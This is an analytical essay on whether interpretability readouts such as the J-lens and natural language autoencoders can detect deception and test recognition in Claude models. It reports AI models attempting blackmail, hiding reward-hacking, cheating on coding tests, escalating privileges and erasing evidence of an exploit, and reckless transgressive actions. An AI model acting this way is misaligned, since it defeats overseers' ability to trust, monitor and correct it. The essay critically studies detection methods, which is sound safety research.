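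The researchers found these cases by reading J-lens output by hand, so they can't show how often the same words appear when nothing is wrong. An experiment on Sonnet 4.5's preferences had better controls. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then started its reply with the option it had rejected. "BUT", in capitals, appeared in the J-lens right after that option. It was much weaker when the reply began with the preferred option, a factual error or somebody else's implausible choice. It was also much weaker in the version of the model before post-training. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected. The model's earlier choices show that this output conflicts with its preference. "BUT" reveals the conflict, though not what the model would rather have said.

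Anthropic invited outside reviews of the work and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache take the readouts as clear signs of covert deliberation. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is more cautious. He expects the J-lens to be good at suggesting hypotheses, less good at confirming them, and prone to false positives. The case of the forged search results impressed him because he hadn't thought of a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate the model) when he first read it. He and two colleagues reproduced some of the paper's general findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, but not its poetry and arithmetic results.

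### Removing the belief that the scenario is a test

Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in the email scenario. To find out whether this depended on the model recognising a test, Gurnee and colleagues chose 28 tokens that had appeared near the top of the J-lens on six versions of the prompt, including "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and "mock". They removed the directions for these tokens from the layers where the J-lens is most informative, at every position, and ran each prompt 30 times:

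| | Unaltered model | 28 directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Said in its reasoning that this was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The model still declined in 93% of the altered runs, usually because it reasoned that blackmail is wrong. Recognising the test was therefore at most one of several reasons it declined. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, draws the same conclusion.

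Nanda considers the result confounded. Removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and a model that hasn't written that it faces a test may behave differently for that reason alone. As a rough check, we can look at the roughly 52 unaltered runs in which the model didn't say it was in a test. It never attempted blackmail in these runs, whereas we would expect three or four attempts at the rate in the altered runs. This suggests, as Nanda also expects, that the removal did more than stop the model from mentioning a test. But the numbers are small, and the runs without a mention may have come mostly from certain prompts.

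The result would also be stronger with a control that removed 28 unrelated directions, because almost any interference might change the model's behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a similar experiment with such controls. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations on prompts that describe a test and on prompts that don't, and steered against it in 200 audit scenarios. They did the same with directions related to monitoring and to behaving differently when observed. The controls came from pairs of sentences unrelated to these topics, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

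Steering against each test-related direction led to moderately more misaligned behavior and fewer mentions of a test. The control directions had similar but smaller effects, except that one reduced mentions of a test about as much as the test-related directions did. Steering at this strength also degraded output quality. The larger effects of the test-related directions support the idea that recognizing a test affects behavior, but the controls show that some of the change comes from disrupting the model. Disruption could also explain some of the 13 blackmail attempts.

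### Two models trained to misbehave

Researchers can check what a readout reveals by testing it on a model with a known fault. Gurnee and colleagues used two models that others had trained to misbehave.

Marks and colleagues had trained the first model to believe that reward models, which score replies during training, have biases such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The model exploits these biases and hides that fact. Gurnee and colleagues tested it on neutral prompts ("What is 17 times 23?"), prompts related to a bias (a recipe for banana bread) and prompts about the model itself. They checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the top 25 words in the J-lens at the start of the reply. Both words appeared across all three kinds of prompt, most often on those related to a bias. Neither word appeared on any prompt when the researchers applied the J-lens to a comparison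 model without the hidden objective, or when they applied the logit lens to the misaligned model.

This is good evidence that the J-lens can reveal something a model has learned to conceal. But the words also appeared on the multiplication question, where there was nothing to exploit, so they reflect the model's training rather than deception in a particular reply. The researchers also knew which words to look for, whereas an auditor would have had to notice them among more common ones such as "assistant" and "chat". Nanda found the result very impressive as a way to generate hypotheses, but doubts how well it would generalise to ordinary models. He suggests that narrow training of this kind can leave a model representing its training topic all the time.

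MacDiarmid and colleagues had built the other model in stages. They fine-tuned it on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks. Reinforcement learning on real coding tasks then taught it to cheat, and it became misaligned more broadly. Later safety training fixed only part of the problem. Gurnee and colleagues compared the model after each of these stages with a clean version, using 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test the code had to pass. They counted how often words such as "secretly", "trick", "fake" and "fraud" appeared in the J-lens's top ten.

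When the reply had to begin with "I", these words appeared often at all three stages and almost never in the clean version. One of the prompts asked only for a program to check credit card numbers. The signal was weaker over the first 20 tokens of replies the model wrote freely, and absent on prompts unrelated to coding.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the words as a representation of deceptive intent. However, the words were already common after the model had only read the documents, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, so they could reflect the topic of those documents, which the model now associates with coding. Reinforcement learning did strengthen the signal and safety training weakened it, as we would expect if it tracked a disposition to cheat. Researchers could separate the two explanations by fine-tuning a model on documents that condemn the same tricks and checking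 whether "secretly" appears in that model too.

### Graders and clean-ups in the NLA audits

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) write sentences, so they can express relations that a list of words leaves out. Anthropic used one to look for unstated beliefs during the training of Opus 4.8. Reinforcement learning depends on a grader's scores, and a model that thinks about the grader may learn to please it instead of doing the task well. The researchers took the activations at 50 random tokens from each of tens of thousands of training episodes and had the NLA describe them. A Claude-based classifier then judged whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader.

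In about 5% of the episodes, they found such reasoning even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Some of these episodes involved otherwise neutral code or text for users. A further classifier judged that the model was trying to exploit the grader in 0.5% of all episodes, but that figure includes episodes whose prompts did mention grading.

Anthropic calls these results preliminary and doesn't trust the exact rates. With 50 descriptions per episode, even rare errors add up. If one flagged description is enough to flag an episode, and the NLA and the classifier together raise one false alarm per thousand descriptions, they will wrongly flag

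1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

of episodes. Anthropic has some confidence from other early experiments that the NLA isn't just making the grader up, and points out that sampling so few tokens could also make the estimate too low.

The tools may also share mistakes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the evaluators in Anthropic's assessment come largely from one model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same objection applies to the grader result, because the NLA and the classifier are also Claude models.

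In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the NLA helped explain why an early version of the model removed the evidence of an exploit it had devised to gain extra privileges. Bazzani and Mossing report that the NLA described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection, and parts of the exploit as deliberately innocuous-looking. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* is worded more cautiously, describing earlier versions of the model as taking reckless measures and, in rare cases, "seemingly obfuscating" that they had done so.

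A transcript may not show why a model cleaned up, since programmers also delete temporary files out of habit. But anyone who reads about an exploit followed by a clean-up will suspect concealment, and a verbalizer could produce the same guess from the activations. It would help to compare this description with the NLA's descriptions of routine clean-ups. If the NLA also describes those as attempts to avoid detection, its description of this one is little evidence that the model meant to hide the exploit.

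### Features labelled "deception"

It would be simpler to skip the model's beliefs and just watch for a feature labelled "deception". An explainer usually bases such a label on activating texts, and these are likely to be texts about lying, such as crime novels, reports of fraud and advice on avoiding scams. The feature may then track the topic of deception and not the act. Testing this requires inputs in which the topic and the act occur separately:

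| | The model is honest | The model lies |
|---|---|---|
| The text is about deception | It summarises a fraud trial correctly | It gives the wrong verdict on purpose |
| The text is about something else | It reports the company's loss | It reports the loss as a profit |

A feature for the topic of lying would be active in both cases about the trial, while a feature for the act of lying would be active in both lies. If a supposed lying feature is active on the honest summary of the trial, that is a false alarm, and if it is inactive on the false report of a profit, it has missed a lie. Steering would test how the feature affects the model's output. Amplifying a topic feature might make the model write about liars, while amplifying a feature for the act should make the model's own statements less truthful.

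In real incidents, an act of deception and text about deception usually appear together. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic's tools found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation when early versions of Mythos Preview misbehaved. A transcript in which a model removes evidence contains both an act of concealment and text about it, so these features could be tracking either.

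Anthropic also reports that a later model, Mythos 5, sometimes takes reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. This awareness would distinguish a deliberate violation from a mistake. But the same internal signs could appear when a model recognises a forbidden action and declines to take it, so they need to be compared with refusals before anyone uses them to flag violations.

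### Whether beliefs correspond to features at all

A more fundamental objection is that a belief or a deception may not correspond to any single feature. When we say that a model is lying, we explain its behavior by what it believes and intends. A feature is part of the mechanism behind that behavior, and a belief need not have its own part of the mechanism.

The correspondence could fail if a lie is a combination of simpler states, such as a representation of the loss, a prediction of what investors want to hear and a tendency to please, none of which is deceptive by itself. It could also fail if the model stores the same fact in several places and uses different ones depending on the question's wording.

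A belief might also exist only in the way the whole system works. We might say that a chess program knows one move is better than another, although it works this out by searching through possible moves and doesn't store it anywhere as a fact. Looking for the part that contains this knowledge would be a category mistake. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle illustrated this kind of mistake with a visitor who sees a university's colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is.

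Still, some states of this kind do have simple counterparts. Researchers have found directions that reliably make some models refuse requests, without needing a general theory of intentions. But deception involves the model's beliefs, its goals and its expectations about the reader, so it is less likely to have a single direction.

Reading a model's belief about something and comparing it with the model's output may be enough to detect a lie. This should work best for plain facts, such as whether a company made a loss. It is harder for a belief like "this safeguard is adequate", which the model may not represent in any one place. The comparison also fails for a model that tells users what they want to hear without representing whether it is true.

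The J-lens and NLAs avoid part of the objection because they read whole activations, so they could still reveal a belief spread over many features. The blackmail experiment is some evidence that this can work. Removing 28 directions together changed what the model did, so researchers could find and remove at least part of its recognition of the test. But reading one activation at a time is likely to miss a belief that exists only over the course of a long computation.

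### What a fair comparison needs

A readout is worth using if it reveals lies or unstated beliefs that a careful reader of the transcript would miss. Testing this requires cases where researchers already know what the model believes. They can train a fact or an objective into the model, or ask it the same question without any pressure to lie, as Ren and colleagues did in the MASK benchmark. One judge should then see only the transcript, and another should see the transcript and the readout. Giving a third judge the transcript and a readout from a different conversation would show whether extra text alone changes the verdict. To measure false alarms, the test also needs honest transcripts, including some with honest mistakes, role-play and discussions of deception.

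False alarms matter most when the state being detected is rare. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to score evaluation awareness by comparing the log-probabilities of "fictional" and "simulation" with those of 100 unrelated words. They checked the score against an NLA-based method that had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts of Opus 4.6. On those 198 positions and 594 others, the score had an AUROC of 0.85. A typical threshold for a score with that AUROC might catch two thirds of the flagged positions but also flag 15% of the rest. Over all 94,000 positions, this would mean about 130 correct alarms and 14,000 false ones.

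The NLA's results aren't ground truth either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nobody can observe the model's underlying beliefs, so they tested whether their measurements change with the input as expected. Gurnee and colleagues did the same with the J-lens score. Rewriting tests to look like real use lowered the score on all 11 sets of prompts they tried, and significantly on eight. But only ten of 16 sets of evaluations scored higher than ordinary conversations with Claude. Nanda says a positive reading would raise "by a moderate amount" his estimate that a model had silently recognised a test, which seems about right.

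The researchers also gave the J-lens to an automated auditor, which had to judge 18 claims about the model's thinking in six transcripts. It did about as well as an auditor with NLAs on four of the transcripts. It did worse on the other two, scoring 4.5 out of 10 where the model gamed a reward (10.0 with NLAs) and 6.0 where the model unexpectedly replied in Russian (9.9 with NLAs). The comparison favors NLAs because the correct answers came from the NLA study. Every version of the auditor had a readout, so the comparison doesn't show what the auditor could have worked out from the transcripts alone.

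Another test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did have a known answer. An automated auditor had to find out why the model from Marks and colleagues misbehaved, and it succeeded more often with NLAs than with the baseline methods, even without access to the model's training data. This is good evidence that NLAs help find a lasting hidden objective, but weaker evidence that they help spot a lie in a single conversation. The test also doesn't show how often the auditor would wrongly accuse a sound model, since the model it examined was misaligned.

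None of these audits meets all the requirements. The study by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues that Bazzani and Mossing cite comes closer. Its activation-based methods failed to beat a baseline that used only the transcript, and researchers can check the answers by running the model again. But the study tested predictions of how the model would respond to an edited prompt, which may be harder than reading a present belief. Running the same comparison on MASK's questions, with honest answers included, would directly test whether the readouts help detect lies.
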